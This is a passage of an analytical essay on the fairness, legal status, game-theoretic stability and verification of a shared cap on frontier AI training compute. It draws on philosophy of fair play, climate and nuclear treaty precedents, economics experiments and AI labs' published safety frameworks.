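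However, Klosko's argument relies on people having settled the rules democratically. Klosko thinks those who disagree with the outcome should follow it because they had a vote like everyone else. In another of his examples, Clara's neighbours trim the local trees and then tell her to paint the firehouse red. Even if the trimmed trees are worth that much work to her, the demand is unfair because she had no say in it. A fifth company is in much the same position when four others write a cap among themselves. All six signatories of the White House Accord are American (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*), so foreign developers have no vote on any standards the six adopt. On Klosko's view, a non-signatory has a strong duty to respect the exact number only if a legislature, or some other body in which the company had a voice, adopted it.

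Most people agree that consent is void if it was wrong to give it, as when someone agrees to become a slave. The philosopher David Estlund argues that a wrongful refusal is void too, so a company that wrongly rejected a fair cap would have the same duty as if it had signed. Critics reply that whatever makes the refusal wrong may create the duty directly, without any imaginary consent. Simmons similarly suspects that Klosko's theory relies on a disguised duty to help supply essential goods.

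Every developer has a direct duty not to endanger other people, whether or not it has signed an agreement. But that duty does not set the limit at 10^26 FLOP. A non-signatory could meet it by choosing its own limit, provided that limit was equally safe. It has to adopt its competitors' number only if fair play or a law also requires it.

### A company that arrives later

A company founded two years after the cap had no chance to sign or object to it. David Hume doubted that people consent to a government merely by staying in the country where they were born. He compared them to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep, who could leave only by jumping into the sea. The founder of a new AI company, by contrast, knows about the cap when she raises money and could go into another business. If her company then uses the safety tests that the signatories developed, or catches up quickly because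 the frontier has hardly moved, it has accepted benefits in Simmons's sense.

This supports a duty to respect a ceiling that applies to everyone, but it is a much weaker reason to respect quotas based on how much compute each company used before the agreement. A newcomer used none, so it would receive nothing, and the existing companies would in effect have given themselves the whole market. If they want latecomers to owe them anything, they should set aside part of the total for newcomers or agree to redivide the total periodically.

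### Dividing 70 units among three developers

Rawls applies the principle only to just schemes, which Simmons thinks is too strict. By Simmons's reasoning, a developer that gets a fair share cannot refuse to cooperate just because a third company got too little, and the third company, if it accepts any benefit, still owes a correspondingly small contribution. Klosko asks that a scheme be "tolerably fair". None of these views provides a formula for setting a cap, and developers that all want a fair cap may still disagree widely about what it should be.

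Suppose that developers A, B and C train their models with 100, 40 and 10 units of compute a year, 150 in all, and agree to cut the total to 70. They could set a common ceiling, cut everyone by the same percentage, or give everyone the same allowance:

| Developer | Now | Common ceiling | Equal proportional cuts | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 30 | 46.7 | 23.3 |
| B | 40 | 30 | 18.7 | 23.3 |
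| C | 10 | 10 | 4.7 | 23.3 |

The ceiling has to be 30 because C uses only 10 units, which leaves 60 for A and B, or 30 each. Proportional cuts multiply each developer's present use by 70/150, so each loses about 53 per cent.

Each developer prefers a different rule. A prefers proportional cuts, which leave it with 2.5 times as much compute as B and ten times as much as C. C does worst under this rule, and its 4.7 units may be too few to train a competitive model. C would prefer equal shares, which more than double its allowance. B does best under the common ceiling, where it gets as much compute as A and gives up only a quarter of its own. If the three voted on two rules at a time, the ceiling would beat each of the others by two votes to one. That would show that the ceiling suits the company in the middle, but not that it is the fairest rule.

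The ceiling also may not last. If C grew to 30 units, the total would rise to 90, and the parties would have to lower the ceiling to 23.3 to bring the total back to 70. A common ceiling with a fixed total becomes equal shares once every developer is large enough to reach the ceiling.

A different problem with equal shares is that C may lack the chips to use all of its 23.3 units. If C could sell the 13.3 units it doesn't need, A could buy them and get back up to 36.7. The agreement would then be a way for A, the leader, to pay C, the smallest company, for its cooperation. That might be quite fair, though A probably wouldn't call it fair.

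The actual proposals differ in the same way. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets one ceiling for every training run but doesn't fix a total. The AI Futures Project's domestic rules set limits as percentages of each company's own compute, so a company with ten times as many chips may do ten times as much capabilities research. They partly make up for this by requiring companies to publish their safety research, which smaller competitors could learn from.

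C might be better off under any of these rules than in an unlimited race but still complain that it got the worst one. Some philosophers find the principle of fair play too conservative because it favours whichever scheme already exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people with a duty to support a scheme may still try to change it. C could keep to 4.7 units this year and campaign for equal shares next year.

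### Rival principles from climate policy

Governments and philosophers have argued for decades about how to divide a similar cap, the total amount of carbon dioxide the world can emit while keeping global warming below a given temperature.

Proportional cuts correspond to what climate negotiators call grandfathering, where those who have emitted most keep the largest allowances. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol came close to this by setting most rich countries' targets relative to their own 1990 emissions. Few philosophers defend grandfathering on principle, because having used a lot of something is not an obvious reason to deserve more of it. The practical defence is that large emitters built their economies around their emissions and will not sign otherwise, and Developer A could make the same argument about its data centres.

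Past use could also count against the leader, as it does under the principle that polluters should pay. Suppose the parties wanted everyone's total use over last year and this year to be as equal as possible. A has already used 100 units, so it would get nothing this year, while B would get 20 and C 50, bringing both to 60 over the two years. Rich countries object to such rules on the grounds that they didn't know about global warming when they started burning coal. Leading AI developers would have trouble making the same objection, since several of their founders have warned about the dangers of AI from the beginning. Their better objection is that a training run that ended last year does not obviously reduce how much others can safely do now, whereas carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere and uses up a limit that everyone shares.

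To divide a cap equally, the parties must decide who gets a share. In climate policy the usual answer is each person, since it would be strange to give Luxembourg the same allowance as India. If each company got an equal share of an AI cap, A could split itself in two. Each of the four resulting companies would get 17.5 units, so A's owners would have 35 units instead of 23.3. If states received shares in proportion to their population, China would get about four times as much compute as the United States, which no American government is likely to accept.

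The philosopher Henry Shue argued in 1993 that poor people's subsistence emissions, for example from growing food, should come before rich people's luxury emissions. It is hard to think of anyone who needs to train a frontier model to subsist. Many people may come to need access to one, for instance because it provides the best medical advice they can afford. Need is therefore a better argument for guaranteed access to existing models than for a larger training allowance, except perhaps for developers working on languages or diseases that the leading developers neglect.

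Finally, the parties best able to carry the burden could carry most of it, whoever caused the problem. A would then normally make the largest cut, though a company with many chips may also have large debts. The 1992 UN climate convention combines several of these ideas in the phrase "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". Parties to an AI cap could combine them too, for example by setting one ceiling for everyone and giving the others cheap access to A's models.

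### Do caps protect the leaders?

Smaller developers suspect that the leaders want a cap to stay ahead. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), David Bellamy of the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models estimates that his institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. If everyone stopped now, he says, whoever has the strongest model would dominate the market. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, expects that the companies that are behind would have to sell themselves to the leaders or close.

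This is a good objection to a freeze that stops every company where it stands, but a weak one to a common ceiling, which stops the leader first and lets the others catch up. Suppose developers agreed not to go below a log-perplexity of 0.75. OpenAI's unreleased model from November, at 0.732, would already be past the limit, while Microsoft, at 0.819, could continue.

However, a ceiling on new training leaves the leader with its existing models. If the ceiling of 30 units applied only to new models, A could go on selling one it had trained with 100 units, and B and C would not be allowed to match it. This would be unjust. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also lets people keep using older models of any size. The parties could require A to withdraw the model or license it to the others on reasonable terms. Or they could raise the ceiling to the level of the best existing model, though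 this would be somewhat less safe.

Costly procedures can also protect leading companies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams for a complicated certification process. AI Central adds that if Congress ever turns the White House Accord into law, the signatories will already have complied with rules they wrote themselves.

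A leading company can sincerely fear a catastrophe and also like being ahead. Outsiders can't easily tell which motive is stronger, but they can see how the company proposes to share the cuts. Its concern for safety is more convincing if it supports a common ceiling under which it would have to cut the most than if it wants every company to stop at its current level.

Open-weight developers, who publish their models' parameters so that anyone can run and modify the models, also fear that safety rules will make this impossible. In July, Microsoft organised a letter in favour of open-weight models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 signatories, including Nvidia and Amazon, and reads it as an attempt to dissuade the US government from restricting such models. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued a few days later that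 making powerful AI widely available protects people from a future in which a few companies and governments control it.

A cap on developers who publish their models also affects the people who use those models for free, which is a reason not to give these developers a lower cap than everyone else. But once they publish a model, they can't recall it or stop others from training it further. Three companies could each take the same published model, add a little training, and end up with something that none of them could have built under the cap. Counting others' later training together with the original training would not be unfair, provided the same rule applied to companies that keep their models private.

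### China and the nuclear precedent

China's government has treated the American calls for a slowdown as hostile, even though China is behind the United States and a ceiling would stop the Americans first. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* quotes the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun complaining of "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition". Amodei had just written that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world.

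China's complaint has some force under Hart's principle, because the restrictions would not be mutual. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* points out that Amodei's plan includes strict limits on exporting AI chips. In July he also called for tighter controls on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the output of another developer's model. China would have to accept a cap on top of restrictions that American companies do not face. The United States could reasonably keep the chip controls until it trusted China to comply, but the arrangement would hardly be mutual if it kept them permanently.

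Some Americans make the opposite complaint, that if a shared cap let China catch up while American companies waited, the United States would give up a lead it had paid for. According to NPR, Trump wrote that only China is happy about a slowdown. Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, has proposed that both countries stop training and releasing new models until they can be sure of keeping AI under control. Such a pause would avoid Trump's objection by preserving the American lead, but it would strengthen China's objection for the same reason.

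If the United States slowed down without an agreement, China would probably owe it nothing under the principle of fair play. Chinese developers would find it easier to catch up, but they would also have fewer new American models to learn from, so they might not benefit overall. China would also have had no more say in the American limit than Clara had in painting the firehouse.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how far countries will accept an unequal division. It is a very pure case of grandfathering, since the five states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 could keep them, while every other party gave up the right to acquire any. In return, the treaty recognises every party's right to peaceful nuclear technology, and all parties undertake to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. India refused to join, and Jaswant Singh, soon to become its foreign minister,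 attacked the system in 1998 as "nuclear apartheid".

The bargain is easier to defend than the bare inequality. Most countries without nuclear weapons are safer if their neighbours don't have any either, even if the five keep theirs. In 1968 nobody could have persuaded the five to disarm first, so the realistic alternative was probably more nuclear states. But this defends the inequality only as a temporary arrangement, and the treaty sets no date for disarmament. The other parties had some leverage while the treaty was due to expire after 25 years, but they gave it up in 1995 when they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely.

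An AI cap that let the leaders keep their strongest models would need similar compensation. The parties could copy the treaty's guarantee of peaceful use by giving everyone access to those models for medicine or research, but they should not copy the open-ended promise. If A may keep its 100-unit model for now, the agreement should name the year in which A must withdraw the model or let the others match it.

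### Does agreeing to unfair terms make them fair?

Suppose C signs an agreement with proportional cuts, knowing it will get only 4.7 units. A may say that C no longer has a right to complain. Whether A is right depends partly on why C signed.

Rawls defends his requirement that a scheme be just by comparing unjust schemes to extorted promises. Simmons rejects the comparison because an extorted promise fails to bind only because it was not made voluntarily, and people can join an unjust scheme voluntarily. C may have wanted a slower race badly enough to accept a poor share under the cap. If so, it has a duty to keep to 4.7 units and can't complain that anyone forced the limit on it. It can still say that the division is unfair, just as someone who knowingly accepts a badly paid job must do the work but may still think the pay is too low. C's consent also doesn't make the scheme fair to newcomers,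 who might receive no allowance, or to C's customers, who will wait longer for better models.

C may instead have signed because it had little choice. According to Axios, Altman has proposed an American-led international body that would certify countries and companies, using access to frontier models and markets as leverage. How far such pressure undermines C's consent depends on what C would have been entitled to without signing. OpenAI is normally free to choose its customers, so if it provides its models only to companies that accept the cap, it is making C an offer. If a government excludes C from a market where it had every right to sell, that is much closer to a threat. The distinction is less clear if a few leading companies together control something C cannot do without, because their refusal to deal with C could then be as effective as a ban.

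Countries face similar pressure. South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975, while the United States, on which it depended for its defence, was pressing it to abandon a weapons programme. South Korea may still have owed the other parties something, because it had its own reasons to want fewer nuclear states and later benefited from the others' restraint.

Pressure matters less if the terms are fair. A legislature that imposes a reasonable cap on every developer does not need their consent, just as it does not need drivers' consent to set a speed limit. Pressure matters most if A uses its power to obtain terms that C would never have accepted otherwise. C's signature then gives A very little basis for insisting that C keep to the cap, though C may still owe something to B because it has benefited from B's restraint.

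Even then, C should not secretly train with 10 units. It can demand a new division or announce that it is leaving, so that the others can decide whether to continue. B also accepted less than an equal share, and a secret overrun would cheat B as much as it would cheat A.

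## Does a cap still bind if others may break it?

A developer that keeps to a cap has to rely on competitors whose training runs it cannot see. Suppose the developer in the opening example and three competitors have agreed to stop at 10^26 FLOP, and it begins to doubt that one of them is complying. Its only reason may be that the competitor would profit from cheating. It may have evidence, such as a former employee's account of a run at twice the permitted size. Or an auditor whom all four companies trust may have confirmed that the run took place. Fear, evidence and proof justify different responses, even though the developer's managers might be equally alarmed in each case.

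### Going first without assurance

Thomas Hobbes gave the classic argument against going first. In *Leviathan* (1651) he imagines two people who each promise to do something for the other later, with no government to enforce the promises. Whoever performs first "has no assurance the other will perform after", and may only be helping an enemy. Hobbes concludes that any reasonable suspicion makes such an agreement void.

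Hobbes adds that the fear must come from something new, such as a sign that the other party does not intend to keep the agreement. Without this condition, developers could easily escape any cap, since they always have some reason to suspect each other. A danger that did not stop someone from making a promise cannot excuse them from keeping it. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic warned in June 2026 that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos and that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", because whoever continued while others paused might inherit the lead. A developer that signed a cap after reading this could not cite the same incentive a month later to justify leaving. The former employee's account would be new, so it might be a valid reason.

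Hobbes is also stricter once the other side has done its part. He answers a "fool" who thinks it reasonable to break agreements whenever doing so benefits him. Hobbes replies that such a person can survive only as long as others mistakenly keep trusting him. If the three competitors have already held back for a year, the developer is no longer being asked to go first, so it has lost the excuse that Hobbes allows.

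Parties can also make going first less risky. Schelling suggested in *The Strategy of Conflict* that people who do not trust each other should divide a large exchange into many small ones, so that nobody risks much at any one time. A cap could run for three months at a time and continue only if every party had reported its training. A developer could also take a small step alone. Anthropic's six-week delay did not depend on what anyone else did, and Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company may extend it if it is unhappy with its progress by January.

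Hobbes's argument fits states better than companies, because companies have a common power over them. If a court would enforce the cap, the developer has little reason to fear complying first. But if competition law makes the cap void, the four companies are in something like Hobbes's state of nature for this promise, even though the police still protect their data centres.

### Restraint that does not depend on others

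Some duties hold whatever other people do. A factory must not poison a river even if another factory upstream already does. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a harder case in 1973. George, a chemist who badly needs work, can get a job developing chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but an older colleague points out that if he refuses, the job will go to someone who will do it with more enthusiasm. If only the consequences matter, George should probably accept. Williams thinks this overlooks an important difference between doing the work himself and failing to prevent someone else from doing it.

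AI companies often reason like the older colleague. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, warns that if one company paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. This might be true, but it is convenient for a company to believe, so the company needs evidence that it holds in the particular case.

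A developer's own risk does not get smaller because a competitor is already taking one. Suppose each of four companies would build a model with an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe is 1 per cent if one company goes ahead and about 3.9 per cent (1 − 0.99^4) if all four do. To justify going ahead, the developer would need to show that its model reduces the danger from the others, for example by defending people against them. Amodei thinks that carefully built AI will be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. He also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely, and he does not make this depend on competitors. Zvi objects that Amodei has not explained how Anthropic would find out that it could not.

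If 10^26 FLOP were a natural threshold above which nobody could control a model, one developer's crossing it would not make it permissible for others to follow. If the cap is a convention, however, much of the reason for stopping at exactly that number is that the others will stop there too. If all three competitors abandoned the cap, a developer that stayed at 10^26 FLOP would be like a Swedish driver who kept left after everyone else had switched to the right. It would still have a duty not to endanger people, but that duty would not require it to stop at that particular number.

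If only one competitor has broken the cap, however, a developer that secretly exceeded it in response would wrong the other two, who have kept their promise. The developer should instead take its evidence to them, so that they can decide together whether to suspend the cap, change it or put pressure on the company that broke it.

### What a breach changes in law

Treaty law does not let a party stop performing merely because it fears that another party will cheat. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires a "material breach", meaning that another party has repudiated the treaty without justification or violated a provision essential to its purpose.

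In 1991 Czechoslovakia started building works that would let it divert the Danube on its own. In May 1992 Hungary announced that it was terminating the two countries' treaty to build dams on the river, and Czechoslovakia diverted the river that October. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), the International Court of Justice held that Czechoslovakia had broken the treaty only when it diverted the water, so Hungary's notice of termination was premature. By the same reasoning, a country that built a data centre large enough for a 10^27 FLOP training run would not yet have broken a cap of 10^26. Governments that want to act at that stage should write a limit on preparations into the treaty.

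A cap on training would clearly be an essential provision of a treaty to limit training, but a trivial violation of it might not be a material breach. Exceeding the cap tenfold surely would be, but lawyers could dispute whether exceeding it by one per cent would.

If the treaty has only two parties, the victim of a material breach may suspend or end it. In a larger treaty, the other parties can do so by unanimous agreement. A single party may suspend its own obligations towards everyone only if the breach radically changes every party's position. The convention's drafters had disarmament treaties in mind for this exception, and a cap on AI training would probably qualify too. A country could not exceed the cap only in relation to the violator, because a model trained with 10^27 FLOP is the same size for every party.

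Article 60 makes an exception for humanitarian treaties, so the law recognizes some duties that do not depend on what others do. For example, a state may not mistreat prisoners even if its enemy has done so. A cap on training is also meant to protect people, but it looks much more like arms control, so a court probably would not extend the exception to it.

A breach does not end the treaty automatically. A state that wants to suspend it must normally notify the others and wait at least three months for objections, except in cases of special urgency. OpenAI is thought to have spent about three months training GPT-4, so a violator might finish a whole training run during the wait.

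A country that never joined may also race ahead, and it would breach nothing by doing so. Scher and colleagues estimate that a halt by the United States and China without global enforcement would hold for perhaps a couple of years before the next closest developer overtook them. The rule on changed circumstances in Article 62 would hardly help, because the parties would have foreseen this danger.

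A withdrawal clause is a better solution. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party must state those events but need not prove that anyone broke the treaty. A similar clause in an AI treaty would in effect let a government leave out of fear alone, if it did so openly and kept to the cap during the notice period. Without a withdrawal clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties rules out withdrawal unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and even then it requires twelve months' notice.

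An easy exit makes a cap less reassuring, but governments may refuse to sign one that they cannot leave. The length of the notice period matters more than the permitted grounds for leaving. If a government must announce its withdrawal a year before it starts a training run above the cap, the others have time to respond, and it gains little by leaving first.

A company can end an enforceable contract after the other side commits a sufficiently serious breach. American sales law also covers mere suspicion, in section 2-609 of the Uniform Commercial Code. A buyer or seller with reasonable grounds to doubt the other's performance may demand written assurance, and may usually suspend its own performance while it waits. If the other party gives no adequate assurance within a reasonable time, at most 30 days, it has repudiated the contract. Many courts apply the same idea to other contracts, and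 developers could write it into a cap. Unlike Hobbes's two strangers, our developer would then have a way to resolve its suspicion. After hearing the former employee's account, it could demand the competitor's training records, and a refusal would itself count as a breach.

### When keeping the cap pays

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation to a famous problem in game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by breaking the agreement whatever the other does, yet both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. Some developers may instead be in what economists call an assurance game, in which each prefers restraint as long as the other shows restraint too. The numbers below show how much one of two developers values each outcome:

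| Outcome for the developer | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks the cap alone | 5 | 2 |
| Both keep the cap | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| It keeps the cap alone | 0 | 0 |

The two columns differ only in the first row. In the prisoner's dilemma the developer wants to be alone at the front, but in the assurance game it would rather share a slower pace, perhaps because it thinks its own uncontrolled model could destroy it along with everyone else.

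Suppose the developer believes that its competitor will keep the cap with probability p. In the assurance game, keeping the cap is worth 3p on average. Breaking it is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. The developer should therefore keep the cap if

3p ≥ p + 1, or p ≥ 0.5.

In this game, a cap can fail even if both developers sincerely want it, because each may race only out of fear that the other will. Good information could prevent this. It does not help in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, because each developer does better by breaking the cap at every value of p.

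Developers' public statements show signs of both games. Altman told reporters that pacing is "in everyone's interest", according to Axios, and said that the break-in at Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and Brockman support limits but also praise competition as a source of progress and a check on concentrated power. Trump's remark that "whoever wins with AI wins" fits the prisoner's dilemma. Even one player with that view may cause trouble by lowering everyone else's estimate of p.

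Zvi wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if all relevant parties joined. This is close to asking which game Amodei thinks he is in. If everyone joined, only one of Amodei's objections to a pause would disappear, the fear that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

Even in a prisoner's dilemma, a developer may keep the cap if it expects to deal with the same competitor for a long time. Let δ be the weight it gives to the next period compared with the present one, so that δ = 0.9 means that a gain next period is worth 90 per cent of the same gain now. If both developers always keep the cap, the developer receives

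3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ).

If it breaks the cap, it receives 5 in each period until its competitor finds out after k periods. Suppose the competitor then races for ever, which leaves both with 1 per period. Breaking the cap is worth

[5 × (1 − δ^k) + 1 × δ^k] / (1 − δ).

Keeping it is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ^k. Rearranged, this gives

δ^k ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

δ must be at least 0.5 if the competitor notices a breach after one period, and at least about 0.84 if it takes four periods, because 0.84^4 ≈ 0.5. So the slower the detection, the more patient a developer must be for the cap to be worth keeping.

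In this calculation, δ also includes the chance that the competition will continue. Suppose a period is three months and a developer discounts future gains by 2 per cent a quarter. If it also sees a 10 per cent chance each quarter that someone will win for good and end the competition, δ is about 0.98 × 0.9 = 0.88. The threat of retaliation then works if competitors discover a breach within five quarters. If the chance of a final victory is 30 per cent, δ falls to about 0.69 and they must discover it within one quarter. A cap is therefore hardest to sustain when AI is advancing fastest, which is also when people are most likely to want one.

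The formula assumes that retaliation takes away everything the cheater gained. Anthropic's worry about inheriting the lead suggests otherwise. If the cheater has pulled so far ahead that racing is worth r to it, where r is above 1, the condition becomes

δ^k ≥ 2 / (5 − r).

The right-hand side is 0.67 at r = 2 and 1 at r = 3. At r = 3, a developer that prefers gains now to gains later would therefore break the cap, however quickly its competitor noticed the violation. Threatening to race would not deter it, so the parties need either a different penalty or a way to stop the run before it finishes.

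Developers are more likely to keep a cap when they gain less by breaking it. Amodei argued, in the essay that the Los Angeles Times described, that a modest slowdown gives up little strategic advantage. If this lowers the value of breaking the cap alone from 5 to 4, δ^k has to reach only one third, and a developer with a δ of 0.76 would keep the cap even if detection took four periods. Restraint can also become more attractive. Amodei asks new employees who joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He finds that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

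Permanent retaliation is simple to analyse but would be foolish in practice. With a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each quarter, a cap would have only about a 36 per cent chance of surviving five years, even if nobody cheated. The threat is also hard to believe, since both developers would soon want to negotiate a new cap. They could instead plan to race for two periods and then return to the cap. If detection takes one period, the cheater gains 2 at first and then loses 2 in each of the next two periods, so this milder threat deters cheating when δ + δ² ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 0.62.

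Matching a violation exactly works badly with small overruns, though it may seem fairer. If one developer trained at 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP and everyone else followed, the cap would rise to that level. A better response would be to subtract the excess, plus an extra amount, from the compute the violator may use in its next run. Exceeding the cap in response also increases the danger that the cap was meant to reduce, while a fine or the loss of a contract does not.

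### Experiments with known and unknown thresholds

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested how people cooperate when they face a danger threshold. In their experiment, 400 students played in groups of ten. Each could buy up to 20 chips, which stood for efforts to prevent climate change. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the other ten €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15.

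Barrett and Dannenberg told some groups that the threshold was exactly 150, and others only that it lay between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. They also varied whether players knew the size of the loss, which in some versions could be anything from €10 to €20. Before buying, the players proposed a target for the group and pledged individual contributions, but neither was binding.

Most groups that knew the threshold bought enough chips. Knowing how much they would lose made little difference. When the threshold was uncertain, cooperation collapsed and groups almost always lost the money. Players in those groups still proposed ambitious targets, but they pledged less than their targets required and then bought less than they had pledged.

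The payoffs explain this difference. If a group knows that it needs 150 chips and has 149, the last chip costs its buyer €1 and saves that buyer €15. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip in that range reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, which comes to €0.20 with the usual €0.05. The uncertainty turns a coordination problem into a prisoner's dilemma, because each chip still costs its buyer €1 even though the ten players together gain €2 from it.

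In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg again used groups of ten but varied how uncertain the threshold was. If it is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of w chips, buying another €1 chip pays for a selfish player when

0.05 + 15 / w ≥ 1,

which requires a range no wider than about 16 chips. Behaviour did change sharply between narrow and wide ranges. Groups often avoided the loss when the uncertainty was small and hardly ever did when it was large. A little more knowledge about a very uncertain threshold would therefore not have helped them much.

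The uncertainty about where AI training becomes dangerous is enormous. Even in the earlier example, where danger jumps somewhere between 10^26 and 10^28 FLOP, the top of the range is 100 times the bottom. Agreeing on a cap of 10^26 FLOP does not narrow that range. The students in the uncertain groups could also name a common target, but it did not help them because nothing happened to a player who fell short of it. A cap set by convention therefore needs its own penalty. If every developer knows that competitors will impose one as soon as anyone passes 10^26 FLOP, passing that number has a definite consequence, even though the danger itself does not begin at a known point.

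The comparison with AI is far from exact. The students risked a small loss, whereas a company might lose a market and a government might lose a war. In the experiments the group's total decided the outcome, but a single AI developer could cross a danger threshold by itself, which makes cooperation harder. But there are only a few frontier developers, and they deal with each other for years, so they have chances the students lacked to build trust and punish cheating. The experiments are better evidence that a target alone is weak than that a cap on AI would fail.

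### What companies may do if a rival goes ahead

The leading developers' safety frameworks already address less careful competitors. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve such frameworks and found conditions for halting development in eight, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These conditions concern dangerous capabilities and missing safeguards, not a fixed amount of compute.

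Anthropic has since changed its position the most. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had committed to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic replaced this policy in February 2026. An executive argued that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

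The old commitment was less firm than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who had pushed for the change, points out that earlier versions of the policy included a warning that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. But the post also accepts that people could easily think Anthropic had bound itself with no way out, and that the company was responsible for this impression. Anyone who relied on the pledge without reading the exception has some reason to feel let down, though less than if Anthropic had broken a promise without exceptions.

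Anthropic's current policy, from July 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also includes promises that depend on competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at no more than five times the cost, or have probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will match or exceed them, and will delay its own work until it can.

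If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily wait.

Anthropic does not promise to stop if it is in a race with a competitor that has an equally capable model and poor safeguards, although it would "strongly consider" pausing. If it thinks the industry is imposing a high risk, and goes ahead partly because other companies would impose much of that risk anyway, it must publish its reasoning. It has to describe how its competitors compare, what benefits it expects and what it has done to encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who help oversee the company, must approve any decision in which this argument plays a major role.

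Anthropic changed its policy because it feared that one careful developer would stop while others went on without strong safeguards. It thought this likely but acknowledges that it had not yet happened. By Hobbes's standard, a party to an agreed cap could not fairly do the same without some new sign that a particular competitor was about to break the agreement. Anthropic was free to act on a general expectation because it had made its commitment alone and had reserved the right to change it, which is also why a unilateral policy is a poor substitute for a cap.

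OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lets the company adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but not merely because it fears that one will. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the risks have changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI's 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* did not replace these rules, because the company continues to use the older framework alongside it.

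The requirement that overall risk must not meaningfully increase may be less strict than it sounds, because once a rival has released a dangerous model, OpenAI could argue that a similar one adds little. A third company could then make the same argument by pointing to both. The one per cent overrun relies on the same reasoning, applied to compute rather than safeguards. The requirement to remain more protective than the rival helps, but it would still allow standards to fall a long way if the rival had almost no safeguards.

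Google DeepMind gave itself the most freedom not to follow its own framework. The February 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* presents some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and says that the company's own adoption of the framework may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar protocols. Google DeepMind could therefore hold back from adopting it even if no rival had released anything dangerous or broken a commitment.

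None of these clauses would suit a shared cap unchanged, because each lets the company judge its competitors for itself. They may also have little legal force, because Anthropic addresses the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate documents, so breaking its promises about competitors would not necessarily break that law. Zvi complains that the company has written one document for the law and another "for real".

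Conditional promises can also fail to start any restraint. If two companies each wait for strong evidence that the other already has strong safeguards, neither may ever receive it. Treaties often avoid this problem by taking effect only when enough parties have joined. The Paris Agreement required at least 55 parties that together produced at least 55 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. An AI cap could likewise take effect once all four developers had signed and admitted the auditor, so that none had to stop first. But the parties must realistically be able to meet the condition. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states and is still not in force.

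## How could a cap be verified and enforced?

A promise that depends on competitors' behaviour is useful only if somebody can find out how they behave. Outsiders have to confirm both that what a developer declares is true and that it has declared everything. The second is usually harder, just as an accountant can confirm the balance of a known bank account more easily than the absence of another.

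### Counting chips and what they did

Training compute leaves physical traces. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) says it is easier to verify than most aspects of AI because it is measurable and only a few companies have a lot of it.

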